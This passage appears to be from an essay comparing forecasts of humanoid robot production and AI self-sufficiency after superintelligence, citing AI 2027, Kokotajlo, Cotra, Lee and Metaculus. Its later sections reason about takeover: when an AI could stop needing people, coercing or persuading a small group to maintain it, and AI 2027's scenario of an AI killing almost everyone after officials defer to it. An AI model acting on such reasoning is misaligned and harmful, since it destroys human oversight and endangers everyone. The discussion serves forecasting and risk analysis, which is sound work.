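Kokotajlo appears to have written the reply to Todd that predicted a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. The reply suggests that a superintelligence could study two decades of data from carmakers and robot companies and, within a week, produce a plan for refitting factories to make a million robots a year. Carrying out the plan would take six months. The reply also cites SpaceX, which seems to get things done about five times as fast as Blue Origin, as evidence that better management can overcome many bottlenecks. The robots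 could be fairly crude. They might need frequent charging, wear out after a year and do some jobs at half of human speed.

A billion a year is more than 80 times the output in *AI 2027* after the same interval. Kokotajlo called these numbers wild guesses, and the gap indicates how uncertain they are. The SpaceX comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a fivefold difference between two companies that buy from existing suppliers doesn't show that all the suppliers could grow a thousandfold.

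Fast forecasts are also not independent of one another. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they basically agree with Forethought's account of the industrial explosion, so the doubling time of about a year in both forecasts doesn't count as two separate pieces of evidence. Inference Magazine criticizes fast forecasts for never specifying what engineers would have to solve. Binder has since gone through the jobs in heavy industry, so the criticism no longer applies to every fast forecast, but it is still fair to make of *AI 2027*.

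Understanding AI expects general-purpose humanoids to need "many years — maybe even decades" of work on handling objects, safety, reliability and cost. Even if someone already had a prototype with every physical ability of a person, Lee thinks it would take another ten to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. His example is Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches. The robots worked well six years earlier and needed no breakthrough, but they still aren't everywhere, perhaps because of repairs and thin profits. A government that wanted missiles would care much less about profit, so Starship's slow spread is weaker evidence of delay in arms factories than in cities.

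Ten of Metaculus's questions form a robotics series that Denain and Rivière released alongside their study. Across the site's robotics questions, which may not all belong to that series, the forecasts imply that useful robots will arrive within a few years:

- One question gives a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video will cost under $20,000 before 2030.
- Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* has an estimate of August 2030.
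- Robots should be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032.
- There is a 50% chance that some military will deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031.
- There is a 25% chance that Russian or Ukrainian forces will deploy a million ground robots in a single year before 2031.

Ukraine alone expected about 30,000 ground robots in 2026, so reaching the last forecast's million in 2030 would take growth of 2.4-fold a year for four years. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year in wartime, so the pace is possible, but both the growth and the war would have to continue until 2030. Only 19 people had forecast the computer question and 16 the house question, so a few new forecasters could move those dates substantially.

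| Forecast | Milestone | Date or interval | Assumption about robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A million robots a month | One year after superintelligence | AI designs better, cheaper robots for converted factories |
| Kokotajlo's reply to Todd | A billion humanoids a year | About one year after superintelligence | Today's bodies are nearly good enough |
| Forethought | Automated factories that reproduce themselves | About once a year | Current physical technology, with AI doing all the thinking |
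| Denain and Rivière | 5–10 million humanoids a year | Three years after demand surges | Robots are already capable; people run the factories |
| Cotra | AI that can sustain itself without people | More likely than not within ten years | Control is a bigger obstacle than bodies |
| Lee | The same | Median of 50 years; under 10% within 20 | Hands, durability and repair costs are far from good enough |
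| Understanding AI | Humanoids that can do general work | Many years, maybe decades | Each new deployment needs a lot of engineering |
| Metaculus | Robots that build a small house alone | August 2032 | Forecasts the robots' abilities directly |

### Real disagreements and different milestones

Some of these forecasts are compatible. *AI 2027* counts robots produced while people still work in the factories, whereas Lee's 50-year estimate is for a world that needs no human workers. Lee accepts that AI-directed workers could sustain a society a decade or more before robots could replace them. The robot build-up in *AI 2027* begins in much the same way, with AI directing human workers.

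Similarly, a robot building a house in 2032 would be consistent with Lee's expectation that machines will take over 95% to 99% of many jobs while a person does the rest. That much automation would change military production enormously, but the machines would not be self-sufficient because they would still need people.

The factual disagreements are narrower, but they would remain even if everyone forecast the same milestone. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough AI, while Lee thinks their hardware is also inadequate. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to make factories and suppliers expand several times faster than they ever have, while Lee expects practical problems to slow progress, as they did with self-driving cars.

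Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots are made and how good their hands are. Lee would also watch how much the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. Lee sees humanoids as the crucial sign because specialized machines usually still need a person to load parts or fix breakdowns. Cotra would count any automation that reduces the number of people needed to keep AI running as a sign.

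The timetable for superintelligence may also matter less to robotics than it seems. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he expects the lack of physical bodies and infrastructure to become the main obstacle once AGI exists in data centers. He and the sceptics therefore agree that the obstacle exists but disagree about how quickly AI could remove it.

### A stronger state or an AI that needs nobody

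A state gains a military advantage as soon as its forces are sufficiently better than its rival's. It can achieve this with better software, or with missiles that people build by hand. It can also employ its citizens and buy from allies. If an arms industry with a million workers automated 99% of its labor, the government could fill the remaining 10,000 jobs within weeks.

An AI could not survive without people if those 10,000 jobs still required them. Lee points out that such jobs are also scattered, since someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile or in the crawl space where a cable has failed. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* concludes that an AI that harms the people who maintain it endangers itself. An AI would therefore have a practical reason not to kill everyone until robots could do the maintenance.

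In *AI 2027*, that takes about two and a half years from superintelligence, ending in mid-2030 when the AI kills almost everyone. This is faster than the 4.1 years at the low end of the industry case above, which counts from AGI. It is possible only because the scenario's automated economy grows faster than Binder's model allows with today's technology. Adding a few years for robots to mature would delay the killing, but not necessarily the loss of control before it, because in the story's 2028, officials almost always accept the AI's recommendations and people willingly build its factories for high pay.

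The number of people an AI needs could fall a long way before reaching zero. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might manage with a small group it had coerced or persuaded to help. Cotra therefore thinks that weaker milestones, such as an AI that needs only 10,000 people, may be more useful to policymakers than full self-sufficiency. Lee doubts that the number could fall to thousands without robots almost good enough to replace everyone.

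Workers' knowledge could be as hard to replace as their manual labor. Lee thinks the world could need decades to restart its chip factories if everyone who worked in them disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of that knowledge because it is profitable to do so, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. But trial and error in a chip factory uses up wafers and weeks of machine time, so it would still add some delay.

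Cotra also mentions a scenario to which most of these calculations would not apply. A superintelligent AI might direct people and robots to build tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines that could replace conventional factories. The formula cannot give a useful estimate of D for that case, because nobody knows how many experiments it would take. Lee thinks it could require decades of new technology, while Cotra finds it hard to put a very low upper limit on its probability.
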